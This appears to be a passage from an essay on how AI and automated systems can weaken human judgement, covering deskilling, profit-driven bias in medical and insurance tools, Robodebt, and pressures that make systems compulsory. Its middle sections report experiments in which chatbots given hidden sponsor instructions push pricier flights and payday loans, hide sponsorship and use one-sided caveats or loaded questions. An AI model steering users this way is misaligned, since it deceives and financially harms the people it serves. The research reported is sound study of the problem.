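Some tools make people better at a task. Professional Go players made better moves after the program AlphaGo defeated one of the world's best players in 2016, apparently because they studied how such programs played. They still had to choose their own moves during games. In colonoscopy, Pedersen and colleagues expected AI to teach doctors lasting skills but couldn't show that it had. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection didn't decline after an AI tool was introduced, and the doctors who were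 best at detection kept improving. Doctors may improve over three years anyway, so the tool might not have caused the improvement.

Losing a skill can also be harmless, as Buijsman and colleagues argue about programmers who rely on a coding assistant. *Who's in Charge?* counts deskilling as disempowering only when people need the skill to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on those values. Someone who has GPS is not disempowered in this sense by losing the ability to navigate by the stars.

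Good evidence supports relying on some medical tools. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which AI-supported screening found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. It cut the screen-reading workload by 44%, and no more cancers were found between screening rounds than with standard reading. If radiologists who work this way become somewhat slower at reading scans without AI, a patient might reasonably accept that.

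The argument depends on the tool being reliable, and on someone noticing if it isn't. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), before anyone outside the company that made it had evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who sees one alert at a time can't easily detect this. Keeping up her own skill would help her with each patient, but the hospital also needs someone to compare the program's warnings with the outcomes of thousands of patients.

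A hospital can safely lose a skill if the tool that replaces it rarely fails and someone would notice when it does. Under those conditions, Ruth's doctors could probably forget how to calculate a drug dose by hand. It is harder to give up the skill of setting her discharge date, because no later test result will show how much risk was right for her.

### Moral deskilling

The philosopher Shannon Vallor extended the idea of deskilling to ethics in a 2015 article in *Philosophy & Technology*. She argued that moral judgement is a skill people build through practice, as machinists build theirs. They learn to be fair or compassionate by facing hard cases, getting some wrong and trying again. If machines take over those cases, people may never develop the skill, or may lose it. Her examples included autonomous weapons and robots that care for the sick and the old. She also thought technology could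 strengthen moral skills, for instance by freeing a tired carer to pay more attention to the person they look after.

On Ruth's ward, a young doctor who has never had to weigh an old woman's wish to go home against the danger of her stairs might become good at reading scans but bad at discussing such choices with patients. This could happen even if the program were always right about the date. Greater accuracy would make the problem worse if it gave the doctor even less reason to have those discussions.

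Nobody seems to have tested directly whether delegating moral decisions to machines weakens people's moral skill. A test would have to measure that skill before and after years of delegation, and compare those people with others who had kept making the decisions themselves. It would also need an agreed measure of moral skill, but researchers can't check a decision about what a daughter owes her father the way they can check a diagnosis by sending a polyp to a laboratory.

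The closest evidence comes from conversations in which users asked Claude for moral verdicts, such as whether a partner was "toxic". These conversations show that people delegate some moral judgements, but not that anyone became worse at making them. Some of those users may have had nobody else to ask. In the main sample, the researchers found no clear case of someone adopting a value judgement from Claude and later disowning it, though they warn that people can lose touch with their own values for years without noticing.

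### Which steps have evidence?

The evidence is strongest for the first step of the slippery slope. In experiments with doctors and with the public, many people followed a wrong answer from a machine even when they could have worked out the right one. Most of these experiments last a single session, so they can't show that people check the machine's answers less over the months. The rise in worrying Claude conversations is weak evidence that they might.

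The evidence that experts lose unaided skill comes mainly from the Polish study, which may have exaggerated the effect. The Norwegian trial gives some reason to think that any loss is reversible. The people in both studies had learned the job before the machine arrived, and even the less experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies. But the fear about Ruth's hospital is largely about doctors who will never have set a date without the program, and none of these studies included anyone like them.

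The later steps are extrapolation. No study here shows that losing skill in one task weakens judgement in general, or that it leaves a whole profession unable to resume making its own decisions. Whether a society could lose control that way depends on economics and politics as well as psychology. A single hospital, though, could avoid much of the uncertainty by having half its new doctors set discharge dates without the program for their first year, then testing all of them on the same fifty patients without a computer.

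## Can automated advice and decisions be bent towards profit?

In the experiments on automation bias, researchers planted wrong suggestions to see who would follow them. Companies can also plant suggestions for money, and at least one has admitted it. Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave American doctors free software for keeping patient records. In 2016 it took nearly $1 million from an opioid maker to add an alert that prompted doctors to assess a patient's pain and then offered a menu of treatments that included opioids. The alert appeared about 230 million times before the company withdrew it in 2019.

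The US Justice Department announced in January 2020 that Practice Fusion would pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil cases. The company admitted asking for and taking kickbacks, and Purdue Pharma, which made OxyContin, pleaded guilty later that year to crimes that included paying them. Prosecutors also said Practice Fusion had let drug companies help design its alerts by choosing which medical guidelines to use, setting the criteria for when an alert appeared and sometimes writing the text. According to the court papers, doctors who received the pain alert prescribed long-acting opioids at a higher rate than doctors who didn't. That doesn't prove the alert caused the difference, since those doctors may have seen more patients in pain.

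The alert was a simple rule and needed no AI. Doctors kept the final say over every prescription, but this human review gave patients little protection because the doctors didn't know that a drug company had paid for the menu.

### Where a payment can enter

Suppose again that the company behind the discharge program at Ruth's hospital earns a fee for every bed day the program saves. The company could train the program to minimise days in bed and give little weight to whether patients come back. The program would then tend to set early discharge dates, although nobody told it to send Ruth home too soon.

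The company could also leave the training alone and change what the doctor sees, without showing anything false. The program might list "home" and "home with a visiting nurse" but omit the convalescent ward, where Ruth would use another ten bed-days. It might include a question about whether she has family nearby but none about stairs. Or it might list Thursday first, marked "recommended", and call Saturday an "extended stay".

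A company can also change the risk threshold for refusing to discharge a patient. Say the program estimates a 12% chance that Ruth will be back in hospital within a month, and blocks discharge for anyone above 10%. If somebody raises the limit to 15%, Ruth goes home. The prediction hasn't changed, so a test of its accuracy wouldn't detect the new limit. There may also be a good reason for the change, such as a queue of sicker patients in the emergency department. To tell whether the limit was raised for profit or for a good reason, someone has to know who chose it and what they gained.

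### Insurers and the end of care

The best-known dispute about such a threshold concerns Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans funded by the US government, mostly for people over 65. The government pays these insurers a set amount per member, so an insurer keeps more money if a member leaves a nursing home sooner. UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, owns naviHealth, whose tool nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care by comparing the patient with millions of past ones.

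In November 2023 the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. One patient, Gene Lokken, was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing-home care after 19 days, against his doctors' advice, and that his family then paid for about a year until he died. It also alleges that the company used a tool called nH Predict to override doctors while knowing that it was wrong 90% of the time. UnitedHealth denies this. It says the tool helps staff and families plan care and doesn't decide what the company will cover.

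The 90% figure comes from the share of appealed refusals that were overturned, and according to the same complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would be 20 appeals and about 18 reversals, leaving 9,980 refusals that nobody reviewed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far lower than 90%. But if so few people appeal, an insurer loses very little money by refusing too often.

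Separately from the lawsuit, the medical news site STAT reported in 2023 that naviHealth managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the tool predicted. If so, staff had little room to disagree with it. The majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee also reported in October 2024, based on company documents, that UnitedHealth's insurance arm refused 22.7% of requests for care after hospital in 2022, up from 10.9% in 2020. The company was automating more of the process during those years, but the report didn't establish that nH Predict caused the rise.

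In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the families' claims because Medicare law overrides them. He allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of good faith, partly because the insurance documents said clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The case then moved to discovery, in which each side can demand documents from the other. The ruling decided only that the court could hear these two claims, not whether the tool wrongly denied anyone care.

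Cigna, another insurer, faces a similar dispute over software that matched claims against lists of approved conditions. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had signed off on more than 300,000 refusals over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said the software was a simple sorting tool that helped it pay doctors faster. In March 2025, a judge in California let parts of a lawsuit against Cigna go ahead, again without deciding whether the allegations were true.

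A nursing home that charges by the day also has money at stake. It earns more if Ruth stays longer, and members or taxpayers pay for days she doesn't need. An insurer can therefore reasonably want an independent estimate of how long she should stay. The problem arises when the party that gains from a short estimate also controls the tool and the staff who are supposed to check it.

### Chatbots with a sponsor

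An insurer's tool is hard to study from outside, but anyone can give a chatbot a sponsor and test how it responds. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) set up 23 AI models as assistants on a flight-booking site. In instructions hidden from the customer, they told each model that the site earned commission from certain airlines, and encouraged it to favour those airlines but didn't require it to. They chose the sponsors at random in each trial so that a model's tendency to recommend a particular airline wouldn't distort the results.

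In the first test, the customer asked for a recommendation and the model chose between two flights, one of them sponsored and nearly twice as expensive as the other. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

In the second test, the customer had already chosen an unsponsored airline and asked to book it. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up a sponsored flight every time. GPT-5.1 did so in about 94% of trials when it reasoned before answering, and in 88% overall. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stops. But when models brought up a sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus, which did comparatively well in the first test, failed to disclose it in 98%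 of such cases.

The worst results involved loans. A customer in financial trouble asked for advice, and the model had hidden instructions to promote payday lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Payday lenders make short and very expensive loans. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never recommended them, but the nine other models in this test did so at least 60% of the time.

A defender of the models could say that they were only following instructions, much as a travel agent on commission might. That is partly right, but the instructions left room to refuse, and the models used that room very differently. To see what moved them, Wu and colleagues varied the site's commission and the customer's wealth, and fitted an equation that can be written as:

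log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra price ÷ customer's wealth) + γ × commission in dollars

Log-odds are another way of writing a probability, and α is the model's starting tendency to favour the sponsor. A large β means the model favours the sponsor less when the extra cost would hurt the customer, and a large γ means it favours the sponsor more when the site earns more. Most models responded to the customer's wealth, but their response to the commission was less consistent.

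In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models in May 2026 and found the same pattern. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points. The model seems to have favoured the sponsor by default and stopped mainly when the customer was obviously too poor. That is different from trying to maximise the site's earnings, but a wealthier customer pays too much either way.

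Maier and colleagues also found an easy defence, which was to add a short request to the customer's message asking the model to put every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 47% to 1% across ten models that anyone can download, and from 53% to zero for two older OpenAI models. The table may have added little, because simply telling the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight cut the rate to about 2% on the ten downloadable models. This works well for a customer who mainly cares about price, but someone choosing a surgeon or a school would need to know what else to ask for.

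The exception is harmful products. The two OpenAI models promoted payday lending in all 200 trials, and the other ten did so in 958 of 1,000. These counts came from a keyword search that would also have caught warnings against such loans, but a check of 30 replies suggested this made little difference. Maier and colleagues argue that their request wouldn't help here, because a person in financial distress is in no position to shop around. They didn't test this, however, and asking for a list of cheaper ways to get the money might well help.

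The exact percentages in these experiments are somewhat uncertain because researchers used AI models to grade many of the replies. Maier and colleagues got a sponsored rate of 47%, 65% or 71% from the same replies, depending on which model graded them. With all three models, the rate fell to almost nothing after the customer's request.

### Do people notice?

Those experiments measured what models recommend, but had no real customers to accept or reject the advice. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 179 people use a chatbot for about half an hour and told them the study was about its personality. Some used an ordinary chatbot. Others used one that worked products into its answers, chosen to suit the topic and what it had inferred about the user. A third group used the same advertising chatbot, but with a "Sponsored" link under each answer that contained advertising.

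Between 67% and 88% of the people shown ads noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised these mentions as ads. One said the chatbot seemed to be "just giving suggestions". People rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads. People given labelled ads found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive, yet about half of them said they hadn't noticed the label, and only a handful clicked on it. The chatbot advertised whenever a product was remotely relevant, nearly eight times per conversation. Rarer ads might annoy people less but be harder to spot.

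Tang and colleagues measured opinions more than choices. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular e-book readers pick a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone who ignored all promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
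|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without people noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of books a person named as promoted that really were promoted, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Putting sponsored books first in a chat had little more effect than putting them first on a search page. The effect was much larger when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade. Labels and an advance warning lowered the rate by about 6 points, which could have been chance.

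The chatbots persuaded people partly by attaching caveats and warnings to unsponsored books far more often than to sponsored ones. This was the tactic most closely linked to people choosing a sponsored book, and checking whether the praise for a book is true would not reveal it. The version that hid its purpose is manipulation as defined here, and people who used it still chose sponsored books at twice the rate expected by chance.

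It is less clear that anybody was worse off. Afterwards, people could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. Most stuck with their decision when the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, though the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 points in the groups that the chatbot had tried to persuade and by about 1 point in the search group. A supporter of advertising can fairly say that an enthusiastic bookseller also persuades people and that readers often end up glad. But a book costs a few dollars and people can tell whether they like it, whereas they might not find out for years that a chatbot had steered them into a poor pension.

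### Steering by what the system asks

A system can also favour a sponsor before it recommends anything. Li (2026) tested this with simulated shoppers in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*. One AI model generated a question for the shopper, and a second model, which had no information about the sponsor, made a recommendation based on the answer.

In Li's example, two pairs of headphones have equal battery life. The sponsored pair scores 10 out of 10 for comfort and its rival 4, but on another feature the rival scores 9 and the sponsored pair 4. The system asks only whether comfort matters more than battery life. A shopper who cares most about the other feature can truthfully answer "comfort", and the second model then recommends the sponsored pair. Nobody has lied, and the recommendation follows sensibly from the answer, but by Li's measure the sponsored pair is worth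 0.525 to this shopper and the rival 0.76.

Across 40 test cases, simulated shoppers ended up with the sponsored product 40% of the time after neutral questions. The figure was the same when the first model was told that the platform would profit from one product but that the model should stay helpful. It rose to 70% only when Li ordered the model to leave out the rival's main strength, which made 12 of the 40 shoppers worse off and none better off. The test shows that loaded questions can steer simulated shoppers to a sponsored product, but it gives no evidence that a mild incentive leads a model to ask them. Because the shoppers' preferences were invented, the test also can't show how real people would react.

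The test suggests that this kind of bias would be hard to catch. An AI judge reviewed 20 of the loaded conversations and found every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer, including five that clearly served the shopper badly. An inspector who read only the final recommendations would have passed them all. The judge noticed that all 20 questions were one-sided because Li had asked it to check that separately.

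### Which chatbots carry advertising?

ChatGPT is the largest chatbot with advertising. OpenAI began showing ads in the United States in early 2026, and by 21 October they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The ads appear only on the free plan and the cheap Go plan, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). Free users can turn them off if they accept fewer messages a day.

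Since May 2025, Google has shown desktop users ads in AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results. Microsoft's Copilot also shows ads. Meta said that from December 2025 it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram in most countries. In February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads.

OpenAI promises that it will always label ads and keep them separate from answers, that ads don't influence what ChatGPT says, and that advertisers don't see private conversations. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how this is supposed to work. One system writes the answer, and another reads the conversation to find a suitable ad. If the ad system fails, the user still gets an answer.

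Wu, Tang and Salvi, with their colleagues, all put the sponsor's wishes into the instructions of the model that wrote the answer. OpenAI says it doesn't do this with ChatGPT, which is the main difference between ChatGPT and the laboratory chatbots. The laboratory results therefore don't show that ChatGPT's answers favour advertisers. They are more relevant to a shop or travel site that builds an assistant on one of these models, since the site's owner writes the hidden instructions and earns the commission.

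Outsiders can't easily check OpenAI's promise. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) sent 117 real shopping questions to several chatbots in September. They used both the public websites and the paid developer access that most laboratory studies use. On average, ChatGPT's two versions shared only 12% of their source websites when answering the same question, so a laboratory test can miss what ordinary users see. The public version also stated a personal preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of answers that recommended products, compared with 7% for Google's Gemini. That might make a biased answer more persuasive, but the researchers didn't test whether advertising affected any recommendations.

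### The case for advertising

Advertising lets people use a service they couldn't otherwise afford. OpenAI says in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that ads help keep ChatGPT available to more than a billion people a week. Someone who can't spare $20 a month may get help with a tenancy dispute or a confusing medical letter in exchange for seeing an ad for running shoes. Newspapers, television and search engines have long offered similar bargains. Ads can also be useful. In 16 of Li's 40 cases, the sponsored product was the best one for the shopper.

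A company also has a lot to lose if users stop trusting its advice. Perplexity, an AI search company, started phasing out ads after its executives concluded that ads might make users doubt its answers. OpenAI reports that its own measures of trust have stayed strong as advertising has spread. If ChatGPT began recommending bad products for money, users could move to a rival with no ads. If an instruction to recommend those products leaked, it could cost OpenAI more than the advertiser had paid.

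This works only if users find out. Most readers in Salvi and colleagues' study didn't notice that a chatbot was steering them, and participants in Tang and colleagues' study rated answers containing ads more highly when the ads were unlabelled. Practice Fusion's software was also free, and its alert ran for about three years in front of doctors who had professional reasons to be suspicious of drug marketing. Reputation probably protects people better from a closely watched brand than from a supplier whose name they never see, such as the company behind Ruth's discharge date.

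OpenAI's ads still bring in little money per user. The company said in August that they were generating revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, which is less than a dollar per weekly user. OpenAI may therefore have little reason to risk its reputation for an advertiser, but it could also have strong reasons to look for ads that earn more.

Critics who fear a slippery slope can point to how quickly OpenAI moved into advertising. In 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called ads combined with AI "uniquely unsettling" and advertising a "last resort". Within two years the company was selling ads. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a test of Sponsored Agents in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. These let people who click on an ad talk to a chatbot sponsored by the advertiser. In October, the company added picture ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image.

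So far OpenAI has expanded its ads to more countries and formats without dropping its promise that they won't influence ChatGPT's own answers. A Sponsored Agent doesn't break that promise, because the user has chosen to leave the answer and talk to a business. But it brings a deployed product closer to the persuasive bookseller in the experiment, where more than half of the people who had seen the labels and the warning still chose a sponsored book.

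## How does an optional system become compulsory?

A law can make an optional system compulsory, but so can an employer's order, the closure of the human alternative, the threat of a negligence claim, or competition from people who use it. Someone who distrusts a chatbot that carries advertising can switch to another or stop using chatbots, but Ruth has no such choice if her hospital has no other way of choosing a discharge date.

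### When the state requires it

Australia's Robodebt scheme applied an automated decision system to hundreds of thousands of people who had no choice about it. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, the government adopted the scheme as a budget measure in 2015 to recover supposed benefit overpayments going back to 2010–11.

The scheme relied on income averaging. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the software divided yearly income from tax records by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

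Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other half. She correctly reports that she is earning nothing. To keep the sums simple, say the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight. Her yearly income is A$26,000, so the software assumes she earned A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she claimed:

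(1,000 − 100) × 0.5 × 13 = A$5,850

Robodebt's software has calculated a debt of A$5,850 for a woman who owes nothing. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an expert who reported to the Royal Commission explains that income averaging assumed stable earnings all year. That was unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

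The scheme also moved the burden of proof to recipients. Previously, an officer who noticed a mismatch would usually ask the employer for pay records before claiming a debt. Officers sometimes averaged incomes, mostly when they had no better evidence. Under Robodebt, the department wrote to ask the recipient to explain the mismatch online. If they didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips from five years earlier, the software used the average and the department demanded the money. The early letters left out the phone number of the staff who handled these cases. The department soon went from making about 20,000 such checks a year to making that many a week.

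Appealing helped individuals but didn't stop the scheme. From March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled several times that averaged income couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal those rulings, and it kept averaging other people's incomes. In November 2019 it conceded in the Federal Court that it had no lawful basis for a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato, whose tax refund it had already taken.

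By then the scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Broker Daily's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme 'cruel and crude'*. It wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each, according to The New Daily (2023). A settlement worth A$1.2 billion followed in 2020, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

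In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Albanese quotes the Commission's findings that the Robodebt scheme was "neither fair nor legal" and that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". Schneider (2023) writes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that officials had known from the start that the scheme conflicted with social security law. The Commission made 57 recommendations.

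Robodebt used a fixed rule that anyone could apply by hand, and ministers and officials chose it. A supporter of automation can fairly say that a mismatch in tax records is a good reason to ask an employer for payslips, and that taxpayers have an interest in recovering real overpayments. The government went wrong by treating the mismatch as proof. But the scheme, which took more than four years to stop, does show how an estimate that officers used occasionally became one that people had to disprove.

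### When an employer orders it

On a podcast in August 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, described ordering his engineers to sign up for two AI coding assistants the company had bought. Colleagues had told him it could take months for even half the engineers to start using the tools, but he gave them all until the end of the week to sign up. They didn't have to use the assistants every day yet, but anyone who hadn't signed up would have to explain why at a meeting with him on Saturday. Some had a good reason, such as having just come back from a trip. He fired those who didn't, and admitted that "some people really didn't like it".

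Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the online-shop software company Shopify, told staff in April 2025 that using AI was now "a baseline expectation" and that the company would ask about it in performance reviews. Before hiring anyone, teams had to show why AI couldn't do the work.

Workers don't always comply. In a 2025 survey by Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, 31% of employees admitted to undermining their employer's AI plans. The survey counted refusing to use the tools as sabotage, so the figure probably includes many people who were only reluctant.

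Employers have long chosen their workers' tools, and few people think an accountant has a right to insist on paper ledgers. The Coinbase order also left engineers free to reject the assistant's code. An order to open the discharge program before choosing a date would similarly leave the doctor on Ruth's ward free to choose a different one. An order to accept the program's date would be much more serious, because the doctor also has a duty to Ruth. But if managers start counting how often each doctor departs from the program, the first order can have the same effect as the second without anyone rewriting it.

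### When the human option closes

An organisation can make a system compulsory just by closing the alternative, and its reason may be an ordinary financial one. Suppose a hospital spends £60,000 a year on an office where a nurse works out discharge dates by hand. If 6,000 patients use the office, it costs £10 per patient. If 5,700 of them choose the program instead, it costs £200 for each of the remaining 300. A manager who closes the office can truthfully say that 95% of patients didn't want it. The 5,700 only chose what suited them, but their combined choices gave the manager a reason to close the office that the other 300 still used.

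Indiana took a more direct route from 2006, replacing local welfare caseworkers with online forms and regional call centres under a contract with IBM worth more than $1 billion. Claimants no longer had one person who knew their case, and the new system often treated a missing document as a failure to cooperate. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks reports in her 2018 book *Automating Inequality* that the state refused more than a million applications in three years, 54% more than in the three years before.

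The old system had faults too, including fraud by some caseworkers, so the governor had reasons to replace it. But in 2009 he cancelled the contract for the new one, and the state brought back local caseworkers while keeping some of the technology. This was possible partly because only three years had passed since the change, and many people who knew the work were still around.

### When refusing becomes negligent

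A doctor can also find that a tool has become compulsory because ignoring it is legally dangerous. A patient who sues for negligence generally has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of a reasonably competent doctor and that this caused harm. Courts have traditionally looked to what other doctors do, so a tool that hardly anyone uses creates little risk for those who ignore it. That could change as follows:

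1. Good studies show that a tool catches diseases doctors miss.
2. Professional bodies recommend it, and many hospitals buy it.
3. A doctor who didn't use it misses a cancer, and an expert witness testifies that a competent doctor would have used it.
4. The patient wins, or the insurer settles because it expects to lose.
5. Insurers charge more to cover doctors who don't use the tool, so hospitals require it.
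6. Doctors start following its advice even when they disagree, because a mistake is easier to defend if they made it with the tool.

Courts sometimes hold people liable for not using a device or test even before its use becomes common. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 American case, two tugs lost their barges in a storm. The owners hadn't fitted working radios that could have received the forecast, and few other tug owners had either. Judge Learned Hand still held them liable, because an entire trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". In 1974 the Supreme Court of Washington State applied similar reasoning to eye doctors who hadn't tested a patient for glaucoma when she was in her twenties and early thirties. The profession didn't routinely test people under 40, but the test was cheap and harmless. Both decisions were exceptional, and the state's legislature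 tried to undo the second one the following year.

Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau argued in 2019 that ordinary malpractice law would eventually require doctors to use diagnostic systems that outperform them. They feared that hospitals would then stop paying for human diagnosis, leaving fewer doctors able to notice the systems' mistakes. They proposed changing the law to keep doctors involved.

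There seems to be no reported ruling yet that a doctor was negligent merely for not using AI, but an experiment suggests how a jury might react. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults to judge an imaginary lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. In the brain bleed case, 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI, compared with 73% when the radiologist had overruled an AI that flagged the bleed. Fewer people blamed the radiologist if they learned how often the AI raised false alarms. The participants read a short description, without a judge, lawyers or other jurors, but a hospital's insurer would probably still take notice of the results.

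The same result gives a doctor a reason to avoid AI altogether. A warning that she overrules can be used against her in court, and she can avoid that risk by never switching the tool on. Liability is likely to push doctors towards a tool only once enough of their colleagues use it.

### Does Microsoft's study create a duty?

In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* that a patient's lawyer could cite. Their system, MAI-DxO, simulates a panel of doctors who decide together what to ask a patient and which tests to order. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that it was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases it scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI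 tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that its diagnostic work-ups also cost less.

*SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, tests AI systems and physicians using patient records, without anyone examining a patient. The system or physician gets a short summary of each case, then asks questions and orders tests. A second AI model answers from the patient's full record and makes up a realistic result for any test the record doesn't include. A third model scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 counting as correct.

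The new version of the study had already addressed one criticism. In the version released in 2025, physicians couldn't look anything up and scored only 20% on the journal cases. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that this took away books and colleagues that doctors rely on every day. In the new version, physicians could use textbooks and the internet, and the gap was still very large.

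The study has other limits. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that the researchers couldn't measure false alarms on the journal's cases because none of the patients were healthy. False alarms matter a lot in ordinary practice. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 people who see a doctor about a headache have something dangerous. A tool that found all 10 but wrongly alarmed 5% of the others would send about 50 healthy people for scans. The physicians in the study were also generalists, who would normally send cases as difficult as the journal's to a specialist.

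Besides the score, a court would need to know whether the tool was available to this doctor, whether anyone had tested it on patients like this one, and whether using it would have prevented the harm. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. The scores also do not show how well doctors would perform with the tool, and experiments on automation bias suggest that they would follow some of its mistakes.

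Still, the result should be taken seriously. Human Progress' *AI is starting to beat doctors at making correct diagnoses* describes a separate study in which an AI model had a smaller lead over physicians, finding the correct or a very close diagnosis in about 67% of early emergency cases, compared with 50% to 55% for the physicians. Microsoft's researchers plan to test their system next on sorting patients by urgency in a Boston emergency department. If patients there and elsewhere do better, a hospital that has the tool will find it hard to justify not using it.

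### When rivals use it

Competition can make a system compulsory for people who would all prefer to do without it. By mid-2025, people were sending about 11,000 job applications a minute through LinkedIn, over 45% more than a year earlier, and many were using AI to write them. Employers who receive more applications than they can read have a strong reason to screen them with software.

Suppose applicants who each used to write ten careful applications now use AI to send a hundred. There are no more jobs than before, so the average applicant's chances haven't improved. But if employers choose more or less at random from the larger pile, someone who still writes ten by hand has a tenth of the chance she used to have. She can still refuse to use AI, but refusing now puts her at a disadvantage because other applicants use it. She also can't opt out of the employer's screening software.

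Competition doesn't always leave people worse off. Farmers who refused tractors lost out to their neighbours, but food became cheaper. If hospitals adopt a program because it gets patients home sooner and in better health, pressure on the last holdout to adopt it benefits that hospital's patients. The arms race between applicants and employers looks less useful, since much of each side's extra effort only cancels out the other's.

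### The moral case for compulsion

Some people think certain systems should be compulsory. In *When human beings are like drunk robots* (2017), the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard argued that governments should keep self-driving cars off public roads while they are more dangerous than human drivers. They thought the same reasoning should lead governments to ban human driving once the cars are safer.

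Their comparison with drunk drivers is hard to rebut. Most drunk drivers get home without hitting anyone, but the law still forbids them to drive because they put other people at a much higher risk than necessary. If replacing a sober driver with a machine reduced the risk as much as replacing a drunk driver with a sober one, a sober person who insisted on driving would impose the same kind of unnecessary risk. Enjoying driving would be a poor justification for it. The driver would also give up fairly little by stopping, since passengers still choose where to go and enthusiasts could drive on private tracks.

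There is already some evidence for the factual premise that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. *When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) cites insurance data in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. The data cover 25.3 million miles in a few American cities, and Waymo employees helped write the study. They don't show how the cars would perform on an icy farm track. A ban on human driving would also have to deal with people who can't afford a new car.

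The argument depends on risk to others, so it applies more strongly to Ruth's doctor than to Ruth. Like the driver, the doctor could hurt someone else, in her case by picking a bad date for Ruth to go home. It may be reasonable to require her to check the program first if it is clearly better than she is at choosing the date. If Ruth wants to go home on Thursday against the program's advice, most of the risk is her own.

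### Will institutions stop accepting human decisions?

Krook predicts that compulsion will spread much further. He imagines AI that is far more capable than people and acts in their best interests. Like Kaczynski, he expects people to hand over decisions because the results are better. He expects that once machines make the important decisions, society will "resist human decision-making" because its institutions will prefer faster, more efficient decisions.

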